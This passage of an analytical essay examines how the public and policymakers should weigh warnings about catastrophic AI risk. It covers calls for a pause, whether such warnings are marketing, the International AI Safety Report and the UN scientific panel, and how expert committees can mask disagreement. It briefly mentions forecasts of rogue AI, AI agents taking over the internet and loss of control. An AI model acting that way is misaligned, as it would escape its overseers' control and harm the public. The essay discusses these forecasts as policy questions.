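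Senator Bernie Sanders argued for federal intervention by pointing out that the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Their admission is evidence of a danger, but it doesn't show that his proposal, a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, would reduce it. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress, made a more explicit value judgement, saying that even a 5% chance of an AI-assisted bioweapon, an authoritarian takeover or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. Voters can accept or reject that judgement without knowing anything about AI, but to decide whether to support a pause, they would still need to know how much it would lower the risk.

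On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Because he made a conditional forecast, he was clearer than most about what he expected without the policy he recommended, though he gave no probability.

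LeCun thinks the warnings are overblown, but he also has another reason for opposing them. He expects AI to supply most of the information people receive, and so believes that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" (quoted in TVW). This belief would give even someone who shared Hubinger's forecast a reason to oppose rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

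Some people who appear to oppose LeCun share his worry about concentrated power. Jonathan Richard Schwarz said he left Google DeepMind after seven years because of the power AI laboratories were accumulating. A journalist counting researchers who quit over the dangers of AI would probably group Schwarz with Coxon and against LeCun, though Schwarz's stated reason for leaving was closer to LeCun's concern.

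### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics often dismiss warnings that AI could end the world as advertising, since they imply that the product is very powerful. In September 2026 the technology newsletter Big Technology argued that such advertising would make little commercial sense, because the warnings had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public.

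AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes a subtler motive. By exaggerating the danger and the difficulty of managing it, companies might persuade regulators that only they can do so, and so gain more control over their own oversight. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can profit from being consulted about rules and lose a great deal from a pause. A warning is therefore harder to dismiss as marketing when it comes with a request for strict outside control than when it comes with an offer to advise the government.

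Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as advertising for Anthropic. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers have their own incentives, such as podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says these don't invalidate their warnings.

Likelihood ratios can show how much a motive weakens a statement as evidence. Suppose a company head is 60% likely to be worried if the danger from AI is real and 40% likely if it isn't. If he warns the public whenever he is worried and only then, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Now suppose commercial motives also affect what he says, so that he warns 60% of the time when he is worried and 40% of the time when he isn't. The probability of a warning is then 52% if the danger is real and 48% if it isn't, and the ratio falls to about 1.08. His warning is now very weak evidence of danger, but it still isn't evidence that AI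 is safe. Similarly, if an investor who stands to lose money from regulation says the danger is imaginary, his motive weakens that statement as evidence of safety but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

If the marketing theory is right, staff should be calmer in private than their companies are in public. Coxon reported the opposite. He may have exaggerated, and he could speak only for people he knew, but an anonymous survey of employees could test the theory without relying on anyone's account of their colleagues. Even if every warning is sincere, the forecasts could be wrong. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. If that is right, an estimate of 0.1% is as much guesswork as an estimate of 10%.

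### Two bodies meant to report the science

Governments have set up two expert bodies to describe what researchers know without recommending what to do. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it and decides its contents with the other writers. Countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts.

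Where contributors disagree, the report describes the range of opinion instead of taking a vote. Veiga notes that, on loss of control, the 2026 edition calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". This is more informative than a slogan, but readers can't tell from it how many contributors consider the risk serious. A tally wouldn't represent the field either, because the contributors aren't a random sample of it.

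People who disagree about policy have been willing to put their names to the report, which is a good sign. Bommasani and Stephen Casper took opposite sides in the exchange about evidence, but both worked on the 2025 edition. They could agree on how to describe the evidence while disagreeing about how much of it a government needs before acting.

The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's discussions. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These limits should keep one country or company from dominating the panel and so contribute to the social diversity that Miller wants from a consensus, but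 they don't ensure a representative range of opinions about risk. The panel's annual report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported remarks that three members of the UN panel made in New York on 21 September 2026. Asked about statements such as Coxon's, Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people talked as if AI would either kill everyone or not matter. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the latter.

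Barral, Ressa and Bengio did not estimate the risk in their remarks, though a reader who saw only the headline might conclude that the UN's scientists had rejected the warnings. Barral and Ressa objected to a way of talking about AI, and someone can think a catastrophe quite likely and still believe that frightening people won't help. Bengio wanted a rational global discussion that included the severity of the risks. All three were speaking for themselves, so their comments were not findings of the panel or a poll of its 40 members. As an executive at an AI company, Barral has a commercial interest in calmer language, but that doesn't make her advice wrong.

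### Honest brokers and hidden disagreements

Bengio's advocacy complicates his chairmanships. In August 2024, while leading the International AI Safety Report, Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune and called SB 1047 a "measured first step". Readers who dislike his politics may distrust the report, and those who admire it may mistake his policy views for its findings. Li presents the same problem, since she campaigned against SB 1047 and then helped lead the group that advised California on what should replace it. An argument that advocacy disqualifies one of them would therefore apply to both.

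Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist whose work on disaster losses critics attacked, set out a way of thinking about such roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He describes four:

- A *pure scientist* does research and leaves others to find a use for it.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that decision-makers ask.
- An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy.
- An *honest broker* explains the range of available policies and what each would probably achieve, so that others can choose among them.

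Pielke considers all four legitimate but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. Bengio's article in Fortune was open advocacy because it made clear that he wanted the bill to pass. By contrast, "the science isn't settled, so we should wait" and "the experts have spoken, so we must act" are both stealth advocacy if the speaker presents the policy conclusion as a scientific finding.

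Both expert bodies are closer to science arbiters than to honest brokers, because their main task is to assess evidence. Neither compares how much a pause, mandatory testing and voluntary commitments would each reduce the danger, or what drawbacks each would have. Most of the missing premises depend on that information. An honest broker would have to provide it and decide which policies to include. Leaving out a permanent ban because it seems unrealistic, or inaction because it seems reckless, would be a political choice. A committee of people with opposing views would probably notice more of these choices than a single chair, however fair.

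A committee can jointly accept a statement that not all of its members believe. The members agree to let it stand as the group's position and not to contradict it in public. The philosopher and historian John Beatty described this weakness of committees in "Masking Disagreement among Experts" (2006), his study of the geneticists who reported on radiation in 1956.

Reports on AI could hide disagreement in the same way, even if nobody meant to mislead. Suppose ten contributors put the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 at between 0.1% and 30%. All ten can accept the sentence "loss of control cannot be ruled out". A politician who wants restrictions will quote it as a warning that experts agree on, and one who wants to wait will point out that experts have established only a possibility.

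Contributors could avoid this by publishing their individual estimates beside the agreed text, anonymously if necessary, with every estimate assuming the same stated policy. The spread might embarrass a body that governments set up to provide clarity, and journalists would probably quote the highest number. But readers would learn whether the contributors mostly thought the chance was small, mostly thought it was large, or had split into two groups, which they can't tell from the agreed sentence.
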